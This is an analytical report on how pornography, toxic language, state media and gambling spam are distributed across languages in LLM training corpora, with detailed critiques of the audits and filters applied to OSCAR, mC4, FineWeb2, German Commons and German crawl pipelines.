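The highest pornography rates in the audit were in CCAligned, whose makers matched pages with nearly the same address but different language codes. Volunteers flagged as pornographic 24% of the sample in Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, and 18% of the sample in Wolof, a major language of Senegal. They also flagged 14% of the Latvian sample and 12% of the Afrikaans.

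The Oromo and Wolof figures are very weak evidence of what people write in those languages. Only 2% of the sentence pairs in the Oromo sample were correct, while 38% contained text in the wrong language and 29% contained non-linguistic content. In the Wolof sample, no pairs were correct and 95% contained non-linguistic content. About 60% of the pairs in the Latvian and Afrikaans samples were correct, so their rates may reflect real pages in those languages.

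Caswell and colleagues found a possible reason for errors like these. In their own crawl, half of the text labelled Oromo was English that used the word "essay" at least three times. Their detector identified languages by short runs of letters, and "essa" and "ess" are very common in Oromo. Spam tends to repeat the same words, so it can trigger such errors repeatedly, and much of the text labelled as a small language can be spam in another language.

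Wrong language labels are much less of a problem for large languages. Volunteers rated 91% of mC4's German sample as correct and in German, and 92% of its French sample as correct and in French, compared with an average of 72% across all the mC4 languages they checked. Researchers can mostly ignore wrong labels when comparing German with French, but not when ranking a hundred languages.

### Adult-content tags in OSCAR

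A sample of 100 lines per language is too small to rank languages, so labels for a whole corpus would help. OSCAR 22.01 marks some documents as adult. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) tried three approaches to improve on these tags and tested them on English text from OSCAR.

They first trained classifiers on tweets that people had labelled as hateful, bullying or harmless, then tried two of them on OSCAR. Those two had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 89% and 91% on a test set of tweets. On one gigabyte of OSCAR, they flagged 75% and 79% of documents. OSCAR's own tags marked 23 documents in that gigabyte.

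Jansen and colleagues rejected these results as unrealistic. By the error formula, if 1% or even 5% of the documents were harmful, the classifiers must have flagged most of the harmless ones to reach 75%. Their false-positive rate was low on tweets but very high on web pages, even though the language was the same. A change of language could make a classifier just as unreliable, and a good score on an English test doesn't rule that out.

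For the second approach, they trained a classifier on adult documents from OSCAR and harmless texts from The Pile, an English training corpus. They used only the parts of The Pile that did not come from a web crawl, such as Wikipedia and emails. The classifier flagged 65% of the gigabyte, but it may have learned to distinguish web pages from other text, since only its adult examples came from a crawl.

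The third approach reverses the usual perplexity filter. Jansen and colleagues trained the reference model on 23,702 adult documents instead of clean text and flagged documents with low perplexity. Depending on the cut-off, the filter flagged 0.49%, 0.79% or 1.01% of the gigabyte, which they considered realistic. It also scored up to 99% on their test set, but the harmless texts in that set again came from The Pile, which makes the test easier than the real task.

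Jansen and colleagues then compared the new model with OSCAR's tags on two files of about 119,000 documents each. The first file had supplied some of the model's training examples, and there the model flagged all 28 documents that OSCAR had tagged and 1,187 others. In the second file, which was new to the model, it flagged 1,229 documents, including only four of the 31 that OSCAR had tagged. The researchers suggest that adult pages vary a lot and that the model had learned only the kinds found in the early files.

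They did not run the new model on other languages, but they do list how much text OSCAR tagged as adult in each. For ten languages they also give the total size, so it is possible to work out a rate:

| Language | Total text | Tagged as adult | Adult-tagged text per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2 TB | 2.6 GB | 81 MB |
| Portuguese | 170 GB | 104 MB | 61 MB |
| Dutch | 114 GB | 61 MB | 54 MB |
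| Japanese | 259 GB | 124 MB | 48 MB |
| French | 382 GB | 156 MB | 41 MB |
| Italian | 229 GB | 81 MB | 35 MB |
| Russian | 1.1 TB | 314 MB | 29 MB |
| Spanish | 382 GB | 61 MB | 16 MB |
| German | 497 GB | 77 MB | 16 MB |
| Chinese | 901 GB | 74 MB | 8 MB |

In the table, the rate of tagged text is five times as high for English as for German, but the tags seem to miss most adult text and may miss more of it in some languages than in others. They cover less than 0.1% of the text in every language, while volunteers who read samples of an earlier version of OSCAR found pornography in 1% of English lines and 3% of Spanish ones. English also has the highest rate by tags, but in the volunteers' samples it was below French, Dutch, Spanish and Italian.

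OSCAR tagged 647 megabytes of Swedish text as adult, more than in any other language except English. That is over eight times as much as in German, which has many times more speakers. Perhaps a few large Swedish sites account for most of it. The table is better evidence about what the tags cover than about the habits of German or Swedish speakers.

### Nine languages with almost no toxic text

Jain and colleagues searched more than 100 million documents from mC4 and The Pile for toxic text to build a test for language models, scoring the documents with Perspective API. Their result is the most extreme: for Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish, less than 0.01% of five million mC4 samples (fewer than 500) were toxic.

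Jain and colleagues attribute these low rates to mC4's word filter, very likely correctly. Dutch and French, which readers had found to be the most pornographic of the large languages in unfiltered OSCAR, are both among the nine languages with low rates. Perspective also gives high scores to insults and sexual words, which the filter targets. A document that expresses hatred without any listed word could pass the filter and also get a low score. The low rates therefore show that the filter worked in these nine languages, not that Polish or Korean websites have unusually little toxic content.

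The other languages, including German, had higher rates, though Jain and colleagues don't publish them. The obscenity list may cover German less well, it may miss more words because of German spelling, or German pages may really contain ruder language. The detector may also explain the higher rates. German and Portuguese are the two languages for which Perspective has separate models, and both are in the higher group. But that group contains eight of the 17 languages, so two particular languages would both be in it by chance about one time in five.

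The shortage was so severe that Jain and colleagues had to fill gaps in their test with about 70,000 translated texts. A developer who took the French part of mC4 as a typical sample of the French web would badly underestimate how much toxic text it contains.

### One pipeline, six languages

The cleanest design would put several languages through the same filters and label them with the same tool. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *propella-1*. They used their annotation model, which also produced the safety figures for the German academic crawl, to label 1.63 billion FineWeb2 documents in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish.

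Propella is a family of three small language models that label documents with 18 properties, from writing quality and commercial bias to the countries the text is about. Idahl and colleagues had several large models label documents in 57 languages using a rubric of about 8,000 words, then trained the small models to reproduce those labels. On 3,000 test documents, the largest of the three scored 0.78 for agreement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a combined scale where 1 is perfect.

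The six languages had quite different profiles, although Penedo and colleagues had processed them all in the same way. The amount of advertising and the density of information varied most, while educational value and depth of reasoning varied less. Idahl and colleagues think these differences probably come from the web in each language rather than from the pipeline. They conclude that developers should set separate filter thresholds for each language.

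Content safety is one of the 18 properties, but Idahl and colleagues don't discuss it in their comparison of the six languages. They have released all the labels, so anyone could count the unsafe documents in each. Such a count would have some weaknesses:

- The rubric has five levels: safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful and illegal. "Harmful" includes both hate speech and dangerous how-to guides, so it mixes toxic language with hazardous knowledge.
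- The large models that produced the training labels sometimes refused to process problematic documents. The team labelled a small number of these by hand, so the model probably saw fewer examples of the worst material than of anything else.
- German, French, Italian and Spanish each supplied about 4% of the training documents, and Swedish and Finnish less than 1% each. Idahl and colleagues warn that their test samples may be too small to reveal whether the labels are less reliable in some languages.

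The comparison is still useful for studying toxicity, because the amount of advertising affects every other share. Suppose that in two languages, no shop pages are toxic and 1% of all other pages are. If shop pages make up 20% of the first language's pages and 60% of the second's, the overall toxicity rates are 0.8% and 0.4%. The second language's rate is half the first's only because it has more shop pages. If a quality filter then removes all the shop pages, both rates become 1%.

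So even a perfect detector could find different rates in two languages whose forums and blogs are equally toxic. Comparing the same kind of site across languages, such as German forums with French forums, would help. None of the audits of OSCAR, mC4 or FineWeb2 described here does this.

### State media

Propaganda is easier to compare across countries in one respect, because an auditor can identify it by publisher without having to judge its tone. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* matched page addresses in FineWeb2 to a list of state media outlets. The list comes from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over each outlet. The last column of this table multiplies the two columns before it:

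| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Russia and China have plenty of state media, but state outlets supply only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones because there is so much other text in those languages. In a small language, one national broadcaster can publish a noticeable share of all the web text in that language. For Scottish Gaelic and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, these broadcasters are independent public ones.

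A "controlled" outlet that publishes in a given language may belong to a foreign government. In 2025, for example, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, into the controlled group. Some text may also be labelled with the wrong language. Caswell and colleagues found that most of the Uyghur text in their crawl was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. If FineWeb2 has the same labelling errors, its Uyghur share is unreliable.

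The share is probably low in German. Germany's outlets supplied 2.49 million pages to FineWeb2, all from broadcasters that the database rates as independent. Even if all of them were in German, they would equal about 0.5% of the 496 million German FineWeb2 documents that Idahl and colleagues labelled. Austrian and Swiss broadcasters, and foreign outlets that publish in German, would raise this figure.

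State media also publish a lot in English. Russian state outlets have 8.3 million pages in the English FineWeb and 6.2 million across all the languages of FineWeb2. Chinese state outlets have 2.35 million and 419,000. The English counts are somewhat inflated because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so it may include the same article several times. Still, a developer can't avoid Russian or Chinese state media by leaving out Russian and Chinese text. A corpus of texts from German libraries and courts would contain much less state media than a global English crawl does.

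### State text on other websites

Counting by web address misses state articles that other websites have copied. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They measured the overlap in five-word sequences between every Chinese document and two collections: news articles that the Chinese state had scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus.

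The 1.64% is about eight times the 0.2% found in FineWeb2 by counting by address. The corpora differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but copying must explain much of the difference. In China, newspapers and websites of all kinds print scripted articles. According to the researchers' companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of text from the Chinese Wikipedia's own domain.

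An average across all topics also understates how common state-scripted text is in political documents. *The Register That Trained the Chatbots*, yaqil's commentary on the study, reports that the share rises to between 8% and 24% in documents about Xi Jinping or the Party's central institutions. Shopping pages and recipes have no reason to contain such text, so the overall rate can be low even when the rate is high on topics where a government wants to be heard.

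Waight and colleagues found that further training on this material made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. They audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, Messing, a co-author, gave current models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. These models completed the phrases substantially more often than the older models had.

Censorship also shapes a national corpus by removing text, and toxicity detectors cannot detect missing text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a study by Yang and Roberts (2021) that compared Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia under heavy state censorship, with Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopaedia. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together.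 In the Baidu Baike embeddings, words for democracy, elections and collective action were closer to negative words than they were in the Wikipedia embeddings.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a nationally controlled collection and an international one in the same language. Both are edited encyclopaedias with a similar purpose, so censorship probably explains much of the difference in tone. Both would score very low on a toxicity scale.

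### Gambling and pornographic spam in Chinese text

The 2026 token audit of Chinese corpora found that Chinese web text also contains a lot of spam for gambling and pornography sites. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such spam got into the vocabularies, or token lists, of well-known models. The study examined the tokens of more than two Chinese characters in nine vocabularies.

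| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2 to 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |

In OpenAI's vocabulary, 459 of the polluted tokens advertise gambling and 219 refer to adult content. Most of the rest refer to unofficial game servers and video sites, or are odd phrases with no clear use, so "polluted" covers more than harmful content.

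The table suggests that careful cleaning matters more than the developer's country, so it isn't a simple comparison of national and global collections. Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, which presumably know this kind of spam and have good reasons to remove it. But Google's Gemma has a lower share of polluted tokens than all three, OpenAI's older vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has none, and BLOOM, a multilingual model from an international research project, has no gambling tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary is the exception. The comparison is a little uneven, because a panel of six experts labelled OpenAI's tokens and a fine-tuned language model labelled the others.

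GPT-4o could explain 88% of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones, and it often could not even repeat the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the polluted phrases were common in pretraining data but almost absent from later training, so the model never learned to use them properly.

Zhang and colleagues used the order of the tokens to estimate how much spam the underlying text contained. Frequent phrases tend to enter a vocabulary early, so a token's position gives a rough range for its frequency. They measured this relationship on open corpora whose contents they could count, then applied it to GPT-4o. They estimated that pages related to a single adult film performer made up about 0.5% of its Chinese training data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check that number directly.

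The researchers could examine the text of open data directly, and they estimated that 2% to 3% of the Chinese content in mC4 is polluted. mC4's word filter left almost no toxic text in nine other languages, but it screens for obscene words, which an advertisement for a lottery site need not contain. One of the polluted pages they show, from a Chinese news website, is mostly ordinary news, but the name of a gambling game appears 67 times at the top and bottom.

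A blocklist of gambling sites would not catch that page either, because its address belongs to a news outlet. Many of the phrases also look innocent. One token means "green grass" but refers to pornographic software, which the experts learned only by looking it up in a search engine. A word list translated from English would not include the token.

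## Are curated German collections cleaner than German web crawls?

German is a good test case because it has both large curated collections and large web crawls, and their makers have described them in detail. German Commons, the largest openly licensed German collection, probably contains far less pornography and spam than a German web crawl, since its text comes mostly from old newspapers and books. There is no good evidence that it contains less hateful text. Its makers ran a toxicity audit but misread the classifier's scale. On the correct reading, about 5% of the sampled paragraphs were scored as clearly biased about race or origin, though an unknown share of those were misclassified.

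### Mostly old newspapers and books

Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, describe a collection of 154.56 billion tokens in 35.78 million documents. They wanted every document to carry an explicit open licence, which rules out most of the web. So they went to national libraries, courts, parliaments, research institutes and Wikimedia projects. Their 41 sources fall into seven domains:

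| Domain | Share of tokens | Share of documents | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 47.0% | 37.1% | Digitised historical newspapers |
| Cultural | 35.3% | 17.1% | Digitised books and periodicals, speech transcripts |
| Web | 12.9% | 43.3% | YouTube subtitles, Wikipedia and its discussion pages |
| Political | 2.3% | 0.7% | Parliamentary records, EU publications |
| Legal | 1.9% | 1.4% | Court decisions |
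| Scientific | 0.5% | 0.3% | Open-access papers and books |
| Economic | 0.1% | 0.2% | EU procurement notices |

The largest newspaper source covers public-domain German papers from 1671 to 1994. Another covers the 18th to the early 20th century. Wikinews, a volunteer project, is the only source of current news and supplies about 0.01% of all tokens. Most of the cultural texts date from the 18th to the 20th century.

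Subtitles from openly licensed YouTube videos supply 73% of the tokens in the web part of German Commons. Nearly all the rest comes from Wikipedia, its discussion pages and text files on the code-sharing site GitHub, so even this part is not a crawl in the usual sense. *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers*, an article by Hartel and Dürr about German training data at the AI company Aleph Alpha, mistakenly lists German Commons among the datasets derived from Common Crawl.

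Most of the insults are probably in the Wikipedia discussions and in a set of reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. These make up 26% of the collection's documents but less than 1% of its tokens, so a model trained on the collection would get very little of its training text from them.

Gienapp and colleagues filtered for language, length, repetition, scanning errors, duplicates, personal data and licences. None of these steps targets toxic text, so if the collection is clean, its sources are the reason. A newspaper from 1900 contains no links to adult sites, but it may well contain antisemitic editorials or reports that treat colonised people as inferior. The collection's date range also includes the years of Nazi rule.

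The small share of scientific text is relevant to how much hazardous knowledge the collection contains rather than to how toxic it is. About a fifth of the scientific tokens come from a single historical engineering journal, so the collection probably holds little modern technical knowledge, dangerous or not.

### A score that could not go above 3

For the toxicity audit, Gienapp and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source, 385,467 in total. They scored each paragraph in five categories with a classifier called Celadon. These are the shares of paragraphs at each score:

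| Category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender or sex | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Race or origin | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Religion | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Violence | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

On average across the categories, 95% of paragraphs scored zero. Gienapp and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 7 and treat scores up to 3 as non-toxic. Since no paragraph scored above 3 in any category, they conclude that the collection contains only minimal harmful or toxic text.

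But Celadon cannot give a score above 3, so the last column of the table would have been empty however toxic the texts were. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built it to grade each category from 0 to 3. They developed it at the Paris company PleIAs, and the example code on the model's page, PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier*, picks the most likely of these scores for each category. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, offers a toxicity scorer with the same categories and the same four levels.

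The grades have these meanings in the rubric:

- **0:** the text mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them. Texts with no such content also get 0.
- **1:** it implies biased beliefs or suggests violence without saying so openly.
- **2:** it clearly expresses biased beliefs, but not very aggressively.
- **3:** it openly promotes hatred or a group's superiority, or calls for violence.

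About 1% of the sampled paragraphs, or roughly 4,000, received the worst possible grade for race or origin, but Gienapp and colleagues counted them as non-toxic.

The mistake probably comes from the limits Arnett and colleagues set for total scores. They also add up the five grades, which gives a total between 0 and 15, and treat a total of up to 3 as no toxicity, 4 to 6 as mild toxicity, and 7 or more as toxic. Gienapp and colleagues seem to have applied these limits to each category separately, since their table labels scores of 4 or more "mildly toxic".

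Arnett and colleagues make one exception to their limits and count any text with a 3 in any category as at least mildly toxic, even if it scores 0 in the other four. By that rule, at least about 1% of the sampled paragraphs are mildly toxic or worse. Weights & Biases uses a stricter rule and flags any text that scores 2 or higher in any category, or 5 or more in total. That rule would flag about 5% to 11% of the sample. The range is wide because the published table doesn't show how often the same paragraph scored badly in several categories.

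### How far to trust Celadon

Arnett and colleagues built the toxicity classifier Celadon because ordinary classifiers, which learn from modern web text, do badly on old scanned text. When they tried one on Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection of public-domain text, it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists have similar problems. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal.

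They took two million passages in nine languages, a tenth of them German, from Common Corpus, most of which dates from the 18th and 19th centuries. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 grade every passage, using a prompt refined against only 15 human-graded passages. They also tried GPT-3.5, which tended to grade too leniently, and Claude 3 Haiku, which tended to grade too harshly and refused most often. They then trained Celadon, a much smaller model, on about 640,000 of the graded passages. They included only as many completely clean passages as passages with at least some toxicity, because clean text would otherwise have far outnumbered the rest.

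They tested Celadon on another 133,000 passages that Llama had graded:

| Category | Training passages graded 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender or sex | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Ability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Most of Celadon's plain accuracy figures are high but nearly worthless. It got 98.5% for ability, but a program that always answered 0 would get 97.9% if the test passages had the same mix of grades as the training passages. Arnett and colleagues call these figures misleading and prefer weighted accuracy, which gives the rare grades more influence. By that measure, Celadon is right about 70% to 75% of the time, where "right" means agreeing with Llama, since no human checked most of the grades.

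This matters for the 5% of German Commons paragraphs graded 2 or 3 for race or origin. Celadon disagreed with Llama on about 5% of the test passages in the same category, so errors could explain much of that figure. But Arnett and colleagues found that Celadon's wrong grades are most often one grade too low. The true share could be well below 5% or above it.

Celadon also suits some parts of German Commons much better than others. Gienapp and colleagues started from the German part of Common Corpus, so the old books and newspapers are the kind of text that Celadon learned from, unlike the YouTube subtitles, modern court decisions and online comments. The sample also doesn't match the collection's proportions, because every source contributed about the same number of paragraphs. The 11 legal sources supply roughly a quarter of the sample but only 2% of the collection's tokens, while the four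 news sources supply about a tenth of the sample and 47% of the tokens.

Gienapp and colleagues report negligible differences in toxicity between the domains. If that is right, the proportion of text from each domain would hardly matter. But the result is a bit suspicious, because one would expect comment threads to be ruder than federal law. They also ran a sentiment classifier, which rated 32% of the web paragraphs as negative, compared with 16% of the whole sample.

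The most likely explanation is that Celadon grades violence and bias against groups but has no category for plain insults or other rudeness. The forum comment that calls a rival club's fans idiots would get a 0 in all five categories. The human graders also ignored slurs and offensive words, to match how the language model would grade.

Celadon has no category for pornography either, so the audit did not test for it. Sexual content made up more than half of the toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in raw Common Crawl, so this is where a curated collection should have its biggest advantage.

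Within its limits, the audit suggests that German Commons resembles other historical collections. In the 13 sets of old text that Arnett and colleagues graded, generally less than 5% of passages scored above 0 in any category except violence, and between 0% and 3% scored 3. In German Commons, 6% of passages scored above 0 for race or origin, and 1% scored 3. Arnett and colleagues thought text like this needed treatment before anyone trained on it. They proposed adding content warnings to the milder passages and having a language model rewrite the worst.

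### What two crawl pipelines remove

The makers of German crawl corpora start with much dirtier material and filter it harder. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, describe the data behind ELMOD, a small German and English language model from the Fraunhofer research organisation. For the German part, they processed 107 Common Crawl snapshots up to March 2025 and reduced 4.83 trillion words to 0.94 trillion, or 19%. They also counted what each step removed from one snapshot:

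| Step | Documents left | Share kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,301,223,474 | |
| Language filter | 19,204,588 | 0.83% |
| Line filter | 15,988,956 | 83.26% |
| Document filter | 3,725,618 | 23.30% |
| Address blocklist | 3,683,040 | 98.86% |
| Profanity filter | 3,649,619 | 99.09% |
| Removal of duplicates | 1,865,670 | 51.12% |

The two filters aimed at harmful content, the address blocklist and the profanity filter, together removed about 76,000 documents. The document filter removed 12.3 million, but none of its rules concern harm. They check things like word length, common German words and bullet points.

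More than 2% of German pages may be harmful, because the harm filters ran only on what the document filter had left. Gold and colleagues ran the fastest and most drastic steps early to save computing time. Many explicit pages are little more than lists of search terms, so a filter that requires natural sentences will remove them before the harm filters run. FineWeb2 checks web addresses at the very start, so it would count the same pages as removed by its blocklist.

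The blocklist comes from the University of Toulouse and also covers malware, phishing and fake news. For profanity, Gold and colleagues used the German and English versions of the word list behind C4. C4's makers dropped any document that contained a listed word, but Gold and colleagues dropped one only if listed words exceeded 0.5% of its text. A 1,000-word article could therefore contain five listed words and stay, while a 100-word comment would be dropped for one.

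That removes fewer long articles that quote an insult, but it helps less with pages about a topic whose name is on the list. If the German list includes the word for breast, a 600-word page about breast cancer screening would be removed if the word appeared four times.

After these steps, Gold and colleagues scored the remaining text for educational value and kept only the higher-scoring text, which was 17% of the words in one snapshot. They don't report how much toxic text is left. The earlier experiments with quality filters on Common Crawl suggest that this selection could have raised the share of toxic text.

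Aleph Alpha's corpus went through different filters. In *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2026) started with six crawl snapshots from September 2024 to February 2025, containing 10.9 billion documents. Filtering by web address and language left 664 million documents, applying rules about the text left 376 million, and removing duplicates left 152 million.

The address filter blocks 4.6 million domains and addresses containing words associated with fraud or adult content. It also removes Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites so that developers can add them back in the amounts they choose. Removing these sites slightly raises the share of everything else, including toxic text. Burns and colleagues list no profanity filter for the text itself, so insults on an ordinary forum can get through when ELMOD's pipeline might have stopped them.

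Burns and colleagues sorted documents into five quality levels with six classifiers, two each for grammar, educational quality and "instruction" quality. None was meant to detect toxicity, but one probably does so indirectly. To train the educational classifiers, they had a language model rate 600,000 documents on content, language and spelling, and used the lowest of the three ratings. The language rating covered formality, objectivity and slang, so a comment full of profanity should score low, but hateful text in well-edited prose could still score fairly high.

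"The German part of Common Crawl" can mean quite different sets of pages, depending on the pipeline. Burns and colleagues kept about 6% of documents after checking addresses and language, while Gold and colleagues kept 0.83% after checking language alone. They used different language detectors and different snapshots, and the available figures are not enough to tell which explains the gap.

Filters designed for English can distort the German part further. Hartel and Dürr tested a rule, also used in FineWeb2, requiring a document to contain at least two very common words. With an English word list, the rule rejected more than 87% of the German documents that reached it, compared with 0.6% with a German list. One German page that passed with the English list was an EU research site with a long English abstract. Anyone who audited the toxicity of a corpus filtered this way would learn very little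 about the German web.

### Rewritten and translated German

A language model wrote much recent German training text, so this text is neither curated nor crawled in the ordinary sense. Of the 642 billion words in Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb's three parts, 329 billion are synthetic. Burns and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rephrase or summarise documents from FineWeb2, or turn them into lists of facts or questions and answers. One web page can appear in up to five such versions, which gives its content, good or bad, more weight.

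Gold and colleagues did something similar for ELMOD. They took 84 billion tokens that had just missed their educational cut-off and had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rewrite each text as a specialist textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post. In all three prompts, they told the model to produce the result even if the source was nonsensical or offensive. In the blog prompt, they also told it to make something up from the keywords if there wasn't enough context. In the children's prompt, they asked for a cheerful story.

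The model could therefore have rewritten a conspiracy page that passed the profanity filter as a friendly chapter for ten-year-olds. It may also have dropped or corrected the harmful parts. Gold and colleagues don't report which happened more often. Checking the rewritten text against a word list wouldn't show this, since rewriting removes the rude words. Arnett and colleagues also rewrite toxic passages, but they prompt their model to remove the toxicity and list the changes.

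Other German text is translated from English. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated ClimbMix, an English pretraining corpus, into 725 billion tokens of German. If KletterMix had more or less hateful text than FineWeb2's German part, the difference would reflect the English source, its filters and the translation model, not the content of German websites.

Hartel and Dürr list six open German datasets with about 1.94 trillion tokens in total. Two of them, with about a third of the tokens, are machine translations from English. They argue that a model trained mainly on translations would produce German text describing a world that looks American. By the same logic, the prejudices and conspiracy theories it picked up would be largely American too.

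KletterMix could still be useful for measuring toxicity. Kraus and colleagues kept each document's identifier, so anyone can match a German text with its English original. Running the same detector on both versions would show how much its scores change with language alone, although the translator may soften some insults. Jain and colleagues tried this on a small scale with translated toxic texts, and KletterMix would allow it for millions of ordinary web documents.

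### Four German sources, one rubric

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Idahl and colleagues, who ran their propella annotation model on German Commons (about 36 million documents) and three German web corpora: FineWeb2 (496 million), HPLT 3.0 (645 million) and FinePDFs (36 million), which consists of text from PDF files.

The model rated 21.4% of FinePDFs documents as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% in FineWeb2, and 7.4% as high in educational value, compared with 0.6%. FinePDFs also had about 12 times as much analytical reasoning as FineWeb2. HPLT 3.0, which its makers filtered less, had more fragments and damaged documents than FineWeb2. Two corpora from the web can therefore differ greatly in quality because people put different things into PDFs than into web pages.

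Idahl and colleagues publish no content-safety shares for any of the four. Anyone could calculate them from the released labels, but they would be hard to interpret.

The age of the text could distort the comparison, because propella was trained mostly on documents from web crawls. Its listed sources include a small sample of books (0.07%) but no newspaper archive. The rubric also gives historical discussions of sensitive topics as an example of "mild concerns", so a count that includes this level would probably make German Commons look worse than it is. Counting only the "harmful" and "illegal" levels would be safer. Celadon has the opposite weakness, since it learned from old text and nobody has tested it on modern German web pages.

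The other reason is length. Suppose that each passage of 700 tokens has a probability q of being hateful, and that the model flags a document if any of its passages is. If the passages are independent, the share of flagged documents with n passages is

share = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q = 0.1%, a one-passage web page has a 0.1% chance of being flagged. Documents from the largest newspaper source in German Commons average about 5,400 tokens, or roughly eight passages, so their chance is about 0.8%. Books are far longer, but propella reads at most about 64,000 tokens, or 91 passages, so their chance is about 9%. Books would therefore be flagged about 90 times as often as web pages, even though the text in all three kinds of document is equally hateful. If the model instead rates a document by its overall character, it will miss a single hateful paragraph in a long newspaper, and long documents will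 look less hateful than they are.

An auditor could avoid both problems by cutting all the text into pieces of equal length and comparing similar material. For example, the auditor could compare reader comments from *Der Standard* with comment sections in FineWeb2, and modern court decisions with legal pages.

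## Is dangerous technical knowledge spread like toxic language?

Dangerous technical knowledge may be spread differently from toxic language, but the main evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A search of a Swiss language model's training data found 126 times as many matches in English as in German for one list of offensive words, and 44 times as many for another. For a list of chemical terms, some of them specific to weapons, English had only five times as many. Most of this contrast arises because the English lists of offensive words are much longer than the German ones. A better reason to expect a difference is that developers can filter many of the insults out of a corpus and leave its dangerous technical text in place.

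### A Swiss model trained on a global crawl

Apertus is a family of open language models released in September 2025 by two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the data isn't in English. They also published the code for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can look up what the models were trained on, which most developers of large models don't allow.

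Although the model is Swiss, nearly all of its ordinary text comes from Common Crawl, which is global. The English text comes mainly from FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, and the text in other languages comes from FineWeb2. According to *Apertus*, the developers also collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, mostly court decisions, with some parliamentary records and pages from Swiss web addresses, but left it out of pretraining to keep the process as neutral as possible. A search of the pretraining data can therefore compare languages within a global crawl, but it can't show how a collection built from Swiss institutions would differ.

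The developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if a crawler had copied the page years earlier. This cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers and filtered for toxicity. None of these steps screens for technical hazards.

### A toxicity filter that skipped the English text

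The toxicity filter covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. For each language, the developers trained a classifier on passages that Arnett and colleagues had graded for violence and four kinds of bias. They treated a passage as harmful if it scored above 0 in any category, and made each training set half harmful and half harmless. For Chinese, they added social media comments labeled for sexual toxicity.

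The filter uses a multilingual model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network to turn those numbers into a toxicity score. The developers then dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

A fixed cut like this removes the same share of documents from every language, regardless of how many are toxic. Suppose 2% of German documents and 8% of English ones are toxic, and the scores perfectly separate toxic documents from harmless ones. A 5% cut removes every toxic German document, along with some harmless ones. In English it removes five of every eight toxic documents, so about 3.2% of the remaining documents are toxic.

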